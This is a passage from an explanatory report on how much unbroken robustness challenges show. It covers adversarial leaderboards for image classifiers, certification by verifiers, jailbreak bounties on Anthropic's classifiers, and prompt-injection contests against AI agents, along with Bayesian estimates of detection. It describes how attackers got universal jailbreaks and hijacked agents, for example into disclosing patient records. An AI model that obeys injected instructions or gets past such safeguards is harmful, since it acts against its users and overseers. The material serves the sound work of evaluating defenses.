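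The experiment with queries helps explain the gap. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who could query the network freely fooled it on only 12 fewer photographs than the organizers' first white-box attack did. The network had looked strong mostly because attackers couldn't query it freely, and hiding the weights from someone with thousands of queries would have protected it very little. On MNIST the queries made less difference. In both cases the organizers sent entrants the network's predictions, but emailed results are much less useful to an attacker than thousands of immediate answers.

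Another weakness of the CIFAR-10 black-box leaderboard is that all four entries are the organizers' own. They generally listed only attacks that beat the current record, so several outsiders may have tried and fallen short, or none may have tried. The contest that Brown and colleagues proposed is an extreme case. According to a status note that the software index Ecosyste.ms dates to April 2020, they were still preparing to launch it and had taken defenses only for a warm-up against three fixed attacks. The main contest had no defenses to break, so the lack of a break provides no evidence about robustness.

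These doubts apply less to the white-box leaderboard for MNIST. It lists twelve outside entries from nine people, so capable attackers clearly took part. They had the weights and could measure the effect of every idea on their own computers before submitting. The leaderboard also recorded small advances, since an attack could set a record by fooling the model on just one more image out of 10,000. Like the list of numbers that RSA's makers published for factoring, it shows that people made progress and where that progress slowed. The records then improved by only six images in two and a half years, so it is reasonable to think that attackers had little left to find with the available methods.

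A plateau is less informative if everyone uses the same method, as Spafford's imagined calculator test shows. The names on the MNIST leaderboard suggest that many entries were refinements of gradient search. If the network's thresholds hid useful gradients, those attacks could all have failed for that reason. The Square Attack of January 2020 is an exception, because it uses random search and needs no gradients. It left the network with 88.25 percent accuracy, in the middle of the range for the other outside entries. That result makes it much less likely that hidden gradients were protecting the network.

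Varied attacks are just as necessary on RobustBench. One network kept 75.28 percent accuracy under the standard attacks, enough to rank first, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.10 percent, and it ranks second. Another network's accuracy fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent when attackers used alterations made for the older network it was built on. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defenses and found that no single strategy would have been enough against all of them.

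The MNIST plateau therefore supports the conclusion that, for these test images and changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, the network's robust accuracy is at most 88.00 percent and probably not far below it. This conclusion doesn't extend to larger changes, because the group's own tests showed accuracy dropping sharply just above 0.3.

### From unbroken to proven

The words "probably not far below" are as much as attacks can provide, because each attack only puts a ceiling on robust accuracy. A proof can put a floor under it. For some images, a computer can prove that no permitted alteration changes the network's answer. The share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof is its certified accuracy *C*. If *A* is the accuracy left by the best attack, then robust accuracy *R* lies between them:

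$$C \le R \le A$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs of apples and pears, the best combination of attacks left 890 correctly classified. If a proof covers 850 of those, robust accuracy is between 85 and 89 percent. The other 40 are undecided until someone finds a better attack or a better proof.

Programs that produce these proofs are called verifiers, and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, distinguish incomplete verifiers from complete ones. An incomplete verifier calculates a region that contains every output the network could give for permitted alterations of an image, plus some it could never give. If every output in the region gives the right label, the image is safe. If some don't, the verifier can't determine whether a permitted alteration could produce a wrong label or whether the wrong labels come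 only from the extra outputs. A complete verifier uses the exact set of possible outputs, so with enough time it either finds a permitted alteration that produces a wrong label or proves that none exists. The time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Tjeng and colleagues built a complete verifier for networks whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For each image, it first identifies the units that can behave only one way under every permitted alteration. Every other unit becomes a yes-or-no variable in an optimization problem, which the verifier solves by ruling out combinations. On one MNIST network, with alterations limited to 0.1 per pixel, it found a successful alteration for 4.38 percent of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. That network's robust accuracy on the test set is therefore exactly 95.62 percent.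 No future attack within the limit can lower it, a guarantee that a leaderboard can't provide however long it stays open.

Across the robust networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested in the same work, the verifier found more successful alterations than a strong gradient-based attack did. An attack can therefore reach a plateau, where it stops finding new errors, while some remain.

Robustness is easiest to prove for networks trained with proof in mind, and the Madry group's method doesn't train them that way. *Enabling Certification of Verification-Agnostic Networks via Memory-Efficient Semidefinite Programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) tested an MNIST network that had been trained adversarially but not to make proofs easier. At a limit of 0.1, a common proof method certified only about 1 percent accuracy, while the paper's method certified 88 percent for the same network.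 On CIFAR-10, at a quarter of the challenge's limit, the paper's method raised the certified accuracy of a similar network from 6 to 40 percent. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a weak proof rather than a weak network, just as a high accuracy under attack may reflect a weak attack.

The gap can also be measured by the size of the change to an image. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares the smallest change that PGD needed to fool a network with the largest change that a family of incomplete verifiers could prove safe. On ten MNIST images, the largest proven safe change was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the PGD change for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. For example, if PGD first fooled a network with a change of 0.15 per pixel, the verifiers might prove safe only changes up to a limit between 0.03 and 0.10.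 For networks trained to make proofs easier, the two sizes differed by a factor of less than 1.5.

None of these results proves a lower bound on the challenge network's accuracy under attack. The challenge's perturbation limit of 0.3 is three times the one in the two MNIST accuracy proofs, and a wider limit makes an exact proof slower because more units could be either active or inactive. The best figure for that network is still an upper bound of 88.00 percent, with good but indirect evidence that the true value is close.

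Making a network's robustness provable can also greatly reduce its accuracy. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 percent under the challenge's limit. The best attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64 percent, so only 40 images in 10,000 are undecided. But even without an attack, it classifies only 44.73 percent of photographs correctly, about the same as the Madry group's network under attack. Someone choosing between them would have to weigh a guaranteed 32 percent against an apparent 44 percent.

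Even a valid proof may not cover the program that people run. Proofs usually describe a network as exact mathematics, while computers round numbers and may add them in different orders. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes MNIST networks with hidden faults that depend on the computer's arithmetic. One of them scored 98.11 percent with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 percent with 32-bit numbers, and leading verifiers failed to account for all the ways such networks could run. The researchers planted these faults, so the experiment doesn't show that honest developers often produce them. It matters most to a buyer who gets both the network and its proof from a seller they don't trust. That buyer should verify the network under the same arithmetic they will use to run it.

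## How long did language-model safeguards hold when opened to attack?

After almost four years of white-box attacks, the MNIST network still classified 88 percent of the test digits correctly. One of the best-documented language-model safeguards held for a much shorter time. Invited participants in a bounty program attacked it for two months without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then put a different version online for anyone to attack, and somebody found a universal jailbreak within a week.

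The safeguard, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, consists of two filters, one for what the user sends and one for the model's answer as the model writes it. The developers start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is acceptable in a subject. For example, the rules for chemistry allow a list of common medications but forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to write many example questions and answers. The developers add translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, then train the filters on all of these examples. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

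### The invited bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programs. About 800 people applied, and a Claude model scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all applicants with high scores. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Most invitees had some experience with jailbreaks, and some hunted for bugs full time.

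Participants received a description of how the safeguard worked and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the model answered. A report had to cover all ten to count as a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic also set a rule for how much detail an answer needed to count. It collected answers to the same questions from a model without safety training and listed the main points they had in common. A language model then checked how many of those points appeared in each submitted answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the unrestricted model's answers. For most of the program, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit each report once.

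Participants sent in 113 reports. Reviewers excluded 28 because they were not applicable, dealt with the wrong subject or were later resubmitted, which left 85. No report contained passing answers to all ten questions, though many contained some. The one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software fault that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output filter flagged an answer. Excluding that report makes sense for a claim about the filters, but less so for a claim about the whole system, since a real user would have received the same text.

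### Estimating the hours

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic usually cites is the low end of that range. The central estimate averages about 26 hours per active participant, or a little over three working days in two months. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, about $20 per estimated hour.

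Nobody timed the participants directly. The researchers divided the calendar into slots of equal length and assumed that a participant worked through the whole of any slot in which they sent at least one query. If *d* is the length of a slot and *N* is the number of active slots, added up over all participants, then the estimated total is

$$\hat{T} = d \times N$$

Suppose someone sends queries at 9:05, 9:12 and 9:50. With 20-minute slots, the queries fall into two, so the estimate is 40 minutes. With 10-minute slots, they fall into three, so the estimate is 30 minutes. Because the estimate depends on the slot length, the researchers used a survey to choose it. They asked participants how many hours they had worked and paid $50 for each response, whatever the answer. Using the 69 replies, they picked the slot length that brought the total hours estimated from the logs closest to the total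 reported in the survey.

To get the confidence interval, they repeated this calculation on 100,000 random resamples of the survey responses. They also tested the method on respondents left out of the calculation. An interval had to include about 99.9 percent of the resampled estimates to contain the left-out group's reported total 90 percent of the time. An ordinary 90 percent interval would have made the estimate look much more precise than it was.

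The main remaining weakness is that people may exaggerate or misremember their hours, and Sharma and colleagues accept that this could make the estimate too high. Automated traffic is a smaller problem. When they left out queries that arrived too quickly for someone working by hand, the estimate changed by less than 150 hours.

### The public demo

The filters in the bounty refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use, so Anthropic reworked the method. It then ran automated attacks against reworked filters designed to block chemical weapons content. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 86 percent of the time without the filters and 4.4 percent of the time with them. No single method in the test got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the filters also protected against universal jailbreaks.

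From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with filters for chemical weapons content. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, which Anthropic called levels. There was no prize at first, but on February 5 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

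Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh. According to Sharma and colleagues, one had a universal jailbreak, and another had a borderline case that needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two entrants' methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, although it had promised only $30,000.

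Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, an average of nearly 900 chats and about 11 hours per person. Its chart of the results also gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first question, so the participant count may leave out people who tried that question and never passed it.

The result changed late in the demo. On February 9, Jan Leike, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the classifiers, posted that someone had broken through all eight levels after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Somebody found one before the demo closed the next day. If Anthropic had planned a five-day demo, it could have announced that nobody had even passed all eight levels.

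If the central estimates are right, the demo fell after somewhat less work than the bounty had withstood, so extra effort doesn't explain the different outcomes. Anthropic had changed the filters, the subject, the number of questions and the amount of feedback, and the two results alone can't show which change mattered most. Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the first classifiers came close to preventing universal jailbreaks.

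### Was the demo easier than real misuse?

Anthropic argues that the demo was easier for attackers than real misuse would be, partly because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone who wanted to make a chemical weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were any good, which is slower and much harder.

This is a good argument about novices, the people Anthropic most wants to stop, but it is weaker for someone with enough chemistry training to judge an answer by reading it. Even a novice can usually see whether the filters have blocked an answer, which is useful feedback in itself. The grader may still help explain why attackers beat the demo but not the bounty, since bounty participants got feedback only when they submitted a report and could then try only once more.

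A contest run by Microsoft suggests that skilled attackers can manage with less feedback. It tested prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the system acts for the attacker. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that the top team, a single person, solved 36 levels without being able to read the model's replies. The winner complained about this restriction, saying that a real attacker would test on their own account first. Prompt injection differs from getting eight detailed answers about chemistry, so the comparison is loose, but the result counts against the idea that attackers depend on a grader.

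Anthropic's other argument is that it left the filters unchanged all week. In normal operation it could investigate users who keep setting off the filters and fix any weakness it found. The demo gives this some support, since the average participant had nearly 900 chats, and an account that sends hundreds of suspicious messages should be easy to notice. But monitoring works much better against people who are still searching for a jailbreak than against someone who gets a working one from somebody else and succeeds on the first try. Anthropic also gave no estimate of how long it would have taken to notice and fix the weakness.

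The demo was harder than real misuse in some ways. Participants had a week, while a real attacker can keep trying for months. To win the larger prize, they also needed one method that worked on all eight questions, whereas a real attacker could switch methods between questions. The grader's errors mattered less. It returned a refusal instead of a grade for about 1 percent of submissions, and for 10 percent of those on the fourth question, but most of the people affected ran it again. Anthropic calculated that fixing the errors would have changed only 0.26 percent of the verdicts.

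The demo was therefore probably easier than real misuse would be for a novice working alone on a closely monitored service, but it is hard to say whether it was easier than real misuse would be for a patient attacker who knows some chemistry.

### Contests with many targets

Other public contests have tested many systems at once. Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed twelve published defenses, ran one with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and reported the results in October 2025. The targets were AI agents, which are language models that can take actions in other software, such as sending an email or changing a calendar. Participants used prompt injection, which means writing text that an agent would come across while doing an ordinary task for a user. An attack succeeded if the agent also did what the attacker wanted.

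The contest had 40 challenges, with ten models and five defenses. Participants could watch the agent's actions as it worked, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. For each challenge, the organizers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack, which gave people a reason to keep working after the first success, as the MNIST leaderboard had done by listing every new record.

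Nasr and colleagues compared the human attackers with automated ones in 29 scenarios, each pairing a defense with a model. The fixed attack text from a standard test succeeded in none. An automated search that adapted its attacks succeeded in 69 percent, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded.

The participants achieved that perfect score as a group. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the automated search. If a company had hired only one of these people to test its defenses, several would have held.

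A few detailed figures seem to contradict the perfect score. With a defense called MELON, the success rate against one model is 0.0 percent, and on another challenge the rate against GPT-5 is also 0.0 percent at two settings, both with and without a defense. Rounding could hide a very small number of successes. The contest also required the agent to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's, while the paper's main results count attacks that achieved only the attacker's goal. Either might explain the zeros, but the paper doesn't reconcile them with the perfect score.

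The success rates per attempt also show that some defenses made attacks much harder. With MELON, the rate against one model fell from 11.1 to 0.4 percent, but participants still made 69 successful attacks, so it failed the contest along with the others. With a filter called PromptGuard, the rate against one model rose from 9.3 to 23.8 percent, though the filter is unlikely to have helped attackers. The rates are only a rough guide to a defense's strength, because participants made different numbers of attempts on each challenge and some may have submitted poor attacks many times.

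An earlier contest, held in 2024 for the SaTML machine-learning security conference, let outside teams supply the defenses. It was a capture-the-flag contest, in which attackers win by obtaining something the defender is supposed to protect. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that 39 teams submitted 72 defenses and that the organizers accepted 44 after checking that the defended model was still useful. This check excluded chatbots that would be secure only because they refused every request. The attackers then held 137,063 chats, about 3,100 for each accepted defense. Of the 163 registered teams, 35 broke at least one defense.

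Layered defenses seem to have done better in a ten-day contest run by HackerOne and Hack The Box, a security training company. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, by Bozdemir and Bertollo, who work for the two organizers, reports that simple jailbreaks worked well in some of the 11 challenges while layered defenses still won in others. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active. Fewer than half of the people invited to Anthropic's bounty became active too, so the number of people who sign up for a challenge can be much higher than the number who attack.

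The company Gray Swan regularly hosts red-teaming contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people competed for money to make agents break their rules, such as by disclosing another patient's medical records. Gray Swan used the submissions to update benchmarks and live leaderboards. In a later contest, which NIST helped analyze, participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, says Gray Swan held its prompt-injection contest in late 2025 and five more times by August 2026. Repeated contests can test models as they change, which a single bounty can't do.

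### Bounties on newer models

OpenAI has announced several bounties for universal jailbreaks but appears not to have published results for any of them. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) opened for testing that September. The GPT-5.5 bounty and a private program followed in 2026.

This silence is not evidence that the safeguards held, because the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties were confidential and a winner would probably not be free to announce a success. OpenAI halved the number of questions between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and later doubled the top reward. These changes suggest that nobody was winning, but OpenAI might also have made them because newer models are more dangerous and it wants more people to test them. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announces the larger reward without giving a reason.

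OpenAI has been more open about tests by government experts. It reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring systems, and that OpenAI had used them to measure and improve those systems.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and, according to SecurityWeek, reported that an external bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak. Axios reports in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the model hands certain high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Help Net Security reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* that classifiers trigger the switch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and model distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers.

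A thousand hours is little compared with the effort spent on the 2025 demo. If the demo's participants worked at a steady pace, they reached 1,000 hours on the second day, about four days before anyone passed all eight levels. The Fable 5 safeguards may be much stronger than the demo's, but participants in a bounty of that size would probably have missed the demo's weakness.

Within days of the release, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. It also said that getting past the model's own refusals doesn't disable the separate safeguards.

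*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. These are 0DIN's own counts, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject because it runs a bounty for AI vulnerabilities. Hall considers 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN could test more.

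Anthropic's result and 0DIN's count can both be correct, because Anthropic counted only universal jailbreaks. Fable 5 was broken on the day it came out if any working jailbreak counts, but it was unbroken under Anthropic's win condition. 0DIN's own numbers suggest that it was much harder to jailbreak than the models before it.

Another large test has no result yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an ongoing three-week public bounty on prompt injection, hosted by Gray Swan and sponsored by Reflection and other AI companies.

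The table covers the main challenges, with effort in whatever unit the organizers counted.

| Challenge | Attackers | Effort | Duration | Win condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML capture-the-flag, 2024 | 163 registered teams | 137,063 chats | — | Break one of 44 defenses | 35 teams broke at least one |
| Anthropic's invited bounty | 183 active, of 405 invited | About 4,720 hours | Two months | One jailbreak that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all ten questions | Unbroken |
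| Anthropic's public demo, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours; over 300,000 chats | Seven days | One jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all eight questions | Broken by the seventh day; four entrants passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Agent contest by Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Over 500 | — | — | Agent carries out the attacker's task | At least one success in each of 29 scenarios |
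| HackerOne and Hack The Box contest | 217 active, of 504 registered | — | Ten days | Manipulate the model's output or extract protected data, in 11 challenges | Mixed; layered defenses held in places |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty, 2025 | Vetted applicants and invitees | — | Testing from September 16 | One prompt that clears all ten questions | No published result |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, 2026 | Vetted applicants and invitees | — | Three months | One prompt that clears all five questions | No published result |
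| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | External participants | Over 1,000 hours | — | Universal jailbreak | Unbroken, according to Anthropic |

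## How much should survival change one's estimate of a defense?

Participants in Anthropic's invited bounty reported no universal jailbreak, which is a reason to trust the filters somewhat more. How much more depends on how likely it seemed beforehand that the filters could be broken, and on how likely these participants were to find and report a break if one was possible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these two probabilities.

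### The update

Suppose 1,000 defenses go through public challenges, 900 of them are breakable, and the challenges break half of those 900. The 550 survivors are the other 450 breakable defenses and the 100 that nobody could have broken. Survival makes little difference here, since it lowers the chance that a defense is breakable only from 90 percent to 82 percent.

In general, let *p* be the probability that a defense is breakable before the challenge, and *d* the detection probability. The probability that it is breakable after it survives is

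$$P(\text{breakable} \mid \text{survived}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

The numerator covers breakable defenses that survive. The denominator adds the unbreakable ones, which always survive.

| Before the challenge | After survival, *d* = 0.5 | After survival, *d* = 0.9 | After survival, *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

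Someone who starts at 90 percent needs a challenge that catches about 89 percent of breakable defenses just to reach even odds.

The formula is useful only if "breakable" includes a limit on effort. If it means only that some attack exists, *p* is close to 1 for any language model, given the theoretical findings that NIST cites. At *p* = 1 the formula returns 1 for any *d*, so surviving a challenge would not change the estimate. It is more useful to call a defense breakable if skilled attackers could meet the win condition within, say, 10,000 hours.

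### Choosing a starting probability

The obvious place to look for *p* is the record of earlier defenses. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a simple rule for a related problem, how far to trust a development method that has always worked. If someone starts with no opinion about the success rate and then sees *n* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success next time is

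$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

The same arithmetic applies to a run of failures. If eight defenses out of eight have failed, the probability that the next one will fail is 0.9. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues bypassed give 0.93, and adding the twelve that Nasr and colleagues bypassed raises it to 0.96.

These counts probably exaggerate the failure rate. Researchers choose which defenses to attack, and failed attacks are harder to publish. The Madry group's digit network was also a published defense, and its accuracy stayed close to the group's own estimate. Getting past a defense is also easier than finding a universal jailbreak, so the failure rate under the bounty's win condition may be lower. However, Sharma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production, more than ten years after researchers first described such attacks.

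Littlewood and Strigini warn that the rule applies only if the new product resembles the old ones, and that nobody has a good measure of resemblance for software. A filter trained on thousands of synthetic jailbreaks may or may not resemble previously broken defenses closely enough for the rule to apply. Starting values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.96 are all reasonable for a new language-model safeguard.

### Estimating the detection probability

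Suppose *n* people attack a breakable defense. Each has a chance *q* of finding a break, and each person who finds one has a chance *r* of reporting it. A given person then produces a reported break with probability *qr*. If the attackers succeed or fail independently, the chance that nobody reports anything is $(1-qr)^n$, and so

$$d = 1-(1-qr)^n$$

The bounty had 183 active participants. If each had a 0.5 percent chance of success and would certainly have reported a success, *d* is about 0.60, and a starting probability of 0.90 falls only to 0.78.

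The 0.5 percent is a guess, but the public demo suggests a rough range. Of its 339 participants, one found a universal jailbreak (0.3 percent) and four passed all eight questions by some means (1.2 percent). Using 0.3 percent for the bounty leaves the probability at 0.84, while 1.2 percent lowers it to 0.51. The probability therefore depends heavily on which rate better fits the bounty, and the two challenges were too different to tell.

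The table shows what happens to a starting probability of 0.90 with 183 attackers.

| Chance of finding a break, *q* | Chance of reporting it, *r* | Detection probability, *d* | Probability of being breakable after survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

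If only one in ten successful attackers reports, the challenge provides almost no evidence. The last row has the same detection probability as the first because its attackers are ten times as likely to succeed but a tenth as likely to report, which produces the same number of reports. The two cases are very different for a user of the defense, though, because if the defense in the last row is breakable and nobody reported a break, about eight of the 183 participants should still have a working break.

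For someone outside the company, *r* must also include the chance that the organizers accept the report and announce it. If participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and the company publishes only good news, both *r* and *d* are zero for outsiders.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for cases where something has never happened. If an event has a probability *x* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-x)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *x* gives approximately

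$$x \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true probability were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record over *n* trials would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications from an operation, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

A clean record can be weak evidence of safety. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a dye used in X-ray imaging that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new dye on 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the new dye's reaction rate, twelve times the old dye's rate. If the new dye were as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78 percent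 chance of seeing no reactions among 167 patients.

None of the 183 people in the bounty succeeded, so the success rate could still be as high as about 1.6 percent per person. By the same rule, no success in 4,720 hours means the rate could be as high as one break per 1,570 hours. Sharma and colleagues put the true effort between 3,242 and 7,417 hours, so this limit could be anywhere from one break per 1,080 hours to one per 2,470.

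The rule doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit. That would require a starting opinion about the rate, and Winkler and colleagues show that this opinion affects the result unusually strongly when the count is zero. For the new dye, several starting assumptions that are all supposed to be neutral give 95 percent limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8 percent. If doctors instead expected the new dye to be about as safe as the old one, and were 95 percent sure that it was no more than five times as dangerous, the limit after 167 clean cases would be 0.11 percent.

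Using the upper limit as the estimate can make a defense look stronger, though people often choose it because it seems cautious. Suppose someone uses 1.6 percent, the highest per-person rate that the rule allows, as *q* in the update. Then *d* is 0.95, and the probability that the defense is breakable falls from 0.90 to 0.31. It falls this far because, at that rate, the attackers would very likely have broken the defense if it were breakable.

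Winkler and colleagues describe a real case of the same mistake. One of the three had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening program after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's limit for the false alarm rate, 3 in 13,000, gives a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder. Using their own best estimate of that rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3 percent. The cautious figure would therefore have understated the danger to the child.

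### Whether the bounty and the demo conflict

Participants in the demo found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, while participants in the bounty found none in 4,720. These results may look inconsistent, but chance alone could explain them. If breaks occur at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is

$$P(\text{no break in } t \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

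If breaks came once per 3,700 hours on average, the bounty's 4,720 hours would pass without one about 28 percent of the time. That chance is between 13 and 42 percent across the range of effort that Sharma and colleagues give.

This calculation treats the demo's rate as known, but one event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. A standard 95 percent interval for one event in 3,700 hours runs from about one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours. We can compare the challenges without knowing the rate. If both had the same rate and there was one universal jailbreak in their combined 8,420 hours, the chance that it occurred during the demo is 3,700 divided by 8,420, or 44 percent.

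The comparison looks worse if all four entrants who passed the demo's eight questions count as successes, because the chance that four independent successes would all fall in the demo is under 4 percent. But the bounty required a single report to cover every question, so it has no comparable count of successes.

The arithmetic shows only that the two results would not be strange even if the rates were equal, not that the two defenses were equally strong. They were different systems under different rules, and the bounty's filters were much stricter. Those filters refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, whereas the reworked filters added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Filters that block nearly half of ordinary requests are probably harder to get past.

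### When the assumptions fail

The formula for *d* assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently, but real attackers read the same papers and try the same published tricks. Suppose there is an even chance that the defense has a weakness this community knows how to look for. If it does, each participant has a 1 percent chance of finding it. Otherwise, nobody has any chance. The average chance per person is still 0.5 percent, but *d* is now 0.42 instead of 0.60, and adding people can never raise it above 0.5.

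Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in engineering. Manufacturers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program, hoping the versions won't fail together. In experiments, this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions failed independently. Even teams that never communicate tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

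If the attackers are independent, *d* is about the same for a mixture of strong and weak attackers as for identical attackers with the same average chance of success. But organizers rarely know that average, since it may depend on whether a few very capable people took part.

The hourly calculations assume a constant rate, which may be wrong early in a challenge. Jonsson and Olovsson, in *Security intrusion process*, divide attacks into three phases. Attackers rarely succeed while learning the system, succeed much more often once they apply standard methods, and slow down again when those run out and they have to invent new ones. In the middle phase, the times between breaches fitted a constant rate. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) tested the same assumption on real intrusions and found that other distributions fitted better. The time to the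 first intrusion best fitted a Pareto distribution, in which some systems last far longer than a single constant rate would predict. That pattern could also arise if each system had its own constant rate and these rates differed widely.

The demo looks more like the three phases, since all four successes came in its last two days. If people had worked steadily and the rate had been constant, the chance of that would have been 0.7 percent. That figure overstates the evidence against a constant rate, because one notices such a pattern only afterwards and because Anthropic announced prizes on the third day, which may have drawn in more effort. But if attackers do need time to learn a system, the bounty's hours are weaker evidence than their total suggests. If each participant spent the first ten hours learning, about 2,900 useful hours remain, and the rule of three then allows a rate as high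 as one break per 960 hours.

Organizers can also affect the result by choosing when to stop, but the harm is limited if they report the effort. The blog Decision Science News simulated a tester who always stops halfway to the first defect and then applies the rule of three. Almost all of the resulting limits were above the true rate. Even a tester who stopped just before the first defect would get a valid limit 95 percent of the time, because stopping early means fewer trials and so a looser limit. However, the word "unbroken" becomes meaningless, since such a tester can always use it. If organizers end a challenge because they can see that somebody is about to succeed, others should treat it as broken at that point.

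Selective announcement is more serious, because the missing information never reaches the public. Suppose a company holds separate challenges on five versions of a defense, each with a detection probability of 0.9, and announces only a version that held. If all five are breakable, the chance that at least one survives is

$$1-0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

A breakable defense would survive a single challenge only 10 percent of the time. Someone who starts out 90 percent sure that all five defenses are breakable should end at 79 percent, not the 47 percent that the announcement alone would suggest. The same thing can happen without dishonesty if five companies each run one challenge and only those whose defenses survive publicize the result.

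A company can guard against this by announcing the challenge before it knows the result. Anthropic published the demo's dates in advance and promised to report any successes, and it did so. Its reporting of earlier tests is less complete. In the same post, Sharma and colleagues thank Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK AI Safety Institute for attacking other prototypes, but give no results. The bounty was therefore one of several tests, though the missing results aren't a sign of concealment, since developers normally test and discard prototypes.

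### What a quiet period can predict

Littlewood and Strigini studied software whose failure could kill people, and asked how much a long run without failures can prove. They assume a constant failure rate and, to represent ignorance, treat every possible rate as equally likely at the start. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another *t* hours is

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

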